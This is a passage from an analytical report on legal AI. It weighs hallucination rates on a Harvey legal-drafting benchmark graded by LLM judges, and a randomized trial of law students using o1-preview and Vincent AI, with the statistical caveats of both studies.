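OpenAI's models may really hallucinate this much less when working from documents. The gap is very large, and the check reexamines every flagged statement against the file before counting it. But GPT-6 Sol, which runs the check, might also miss mistakes it would make itself, such as a particular misreading of a clause. Artificial Analysis tested whether the three judges favored their own company's models and found minimal bias, but that test covered only how they graded criteria. It chose GPT-6 Sol for the hallucination check after comparing several alternatives, and its methodology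 gives no figures for bias in that role. Lawyers could settle the question by checking a sample of drafts from several companies' models by hand.

As with *LexAgentHallu*, a judge's single mistake can change its verdict on a whole draft. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a perfect draft with 55 criteria would have a 42% chance of failing. Neither leaderboard includes human lawyers, so it is unknown how many tasks a good associate would complete under the same rules. When a model scores 15%, some of the 85% of drafts that failed may still be useful.

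The criteria can also be wrong. According to Vals AI, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no draft could meet them, and replaced one source document that did not match its task. If each removed criterion belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to complete. This is one reason not to compare current scores with those in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which reported in July that Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%. The July version of the benchmark also had only one judge and no hallucination check.

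The legal technology site LawNext points out that Harvey competes in the market that its benchmark measures, and that the tasks reflect Harvey's view of good legal work. Harvey also trains its own model on tasks with the same structure, which could give it an advantage. That model is not among the 15 entries above, so this should not affect their ranking.

More fundamentally, the benchmark cannot measure how many unsupported statements supplied documents prevent, because every agent receives the client's documents. Nobody could write a useful report on Crestview's contracts without them, so there is no comparison group. The benchmark shows only how many unsupported statements remain when a model has the documents.

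### Law students with and without AI

A randomized trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, comes closer to a direct comparison. They gave 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan six assignments, such as writing an email to a client, drafting a contract and analyzing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in random combinations (Needham 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The students were trained to use AI beforehand (Law360, *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*).

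O1-preview was an early reasoning model with no legal database. Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, used RAG to find legal sources and supplied ready-made prompts for common tasks. Both tools date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

The table gives the results from the first version of the study, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and vLex's press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

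| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, on four of the six assignments | baseline | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher |
| Time taken, on five of the six assignments | baseline | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
| Hallucinations found in all assignments | 4 | 3 | 11 |

(The journal version, published in 2026, gives somewhat different figures for productivity, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* puts the number of students in that version at 137.)

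If every student finished all six assignments, each condition had 254 assignments. The 11 hallucinations with o1-preview then amount to about four per 100 assignments, compared with one or two per 100 in the other conditions. These counts cover only the work students handed in, and students may have caught other errors while editing, so the rates are not comparable with those for agents that work alone on much larger files.

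Students using Vincent AI produced three hallucinations, and students without AI produced four. The press release emphasizes this difference, but it is too small to show that the tool reduces hallucinations. The four do show that people also introduce unsupported statements without a model.

Even the higher count for o1-preview could be due to chance. If o1-preview made no difference to the true rate of hallucinations, a gap at least as wide as 11 to 4 would still appear about one time in eight. If o1-preview and Vincent AI had the same true rate, a gap at least as wide as 11 to 3 would appear about one time in 17. Both calculations assume that hallucinations are independent, and the evidence is weaker still if a few students had several each.

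In the first version of their paper, Schwarcz and colleagues concluded that RAG "does indeed reduce hallucinations." In the abstract of the journal version, they say only that Vincent AI avoids introducing more hallucinations. The later claim fits the data better, because students using Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations in their work as students working without AI.

The trial also cannot isolate the effect of supplying documents, because the tools differed in their models and prompts as well as their access to legal sources. The Stanford test of legal research tools had the same problem. In the trial, some assignments included documents whichever tool the student used.

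o1-preview made the students' work more accurate when the assignment focused on a single document, a complaint, which suggests that supplied documents helped. The model did not need a legal database for this because the complaint contained the relevant facts. But this was one result among many comparisons, and the evidence that AI improved accuracy was otherwise mixed. Neither tool improved the quality of a confidentiality agreement that the students had to draft.

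The two law schools and two law firms, Fredrikson & Byron and Robins Kaplan, funded the study. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their tools but did not fund the study.

No newer trial appears to have compared legal drafting with and without supplied documents. Schwarcz has since studied how people use AI to revise legal writing. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, stronger writers in that work sometimes did worse after revising with AI. Fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the model may explain this. A firm that chooses a model with few hallucinations therefore still has to test what its own lawyers do with the drafts.
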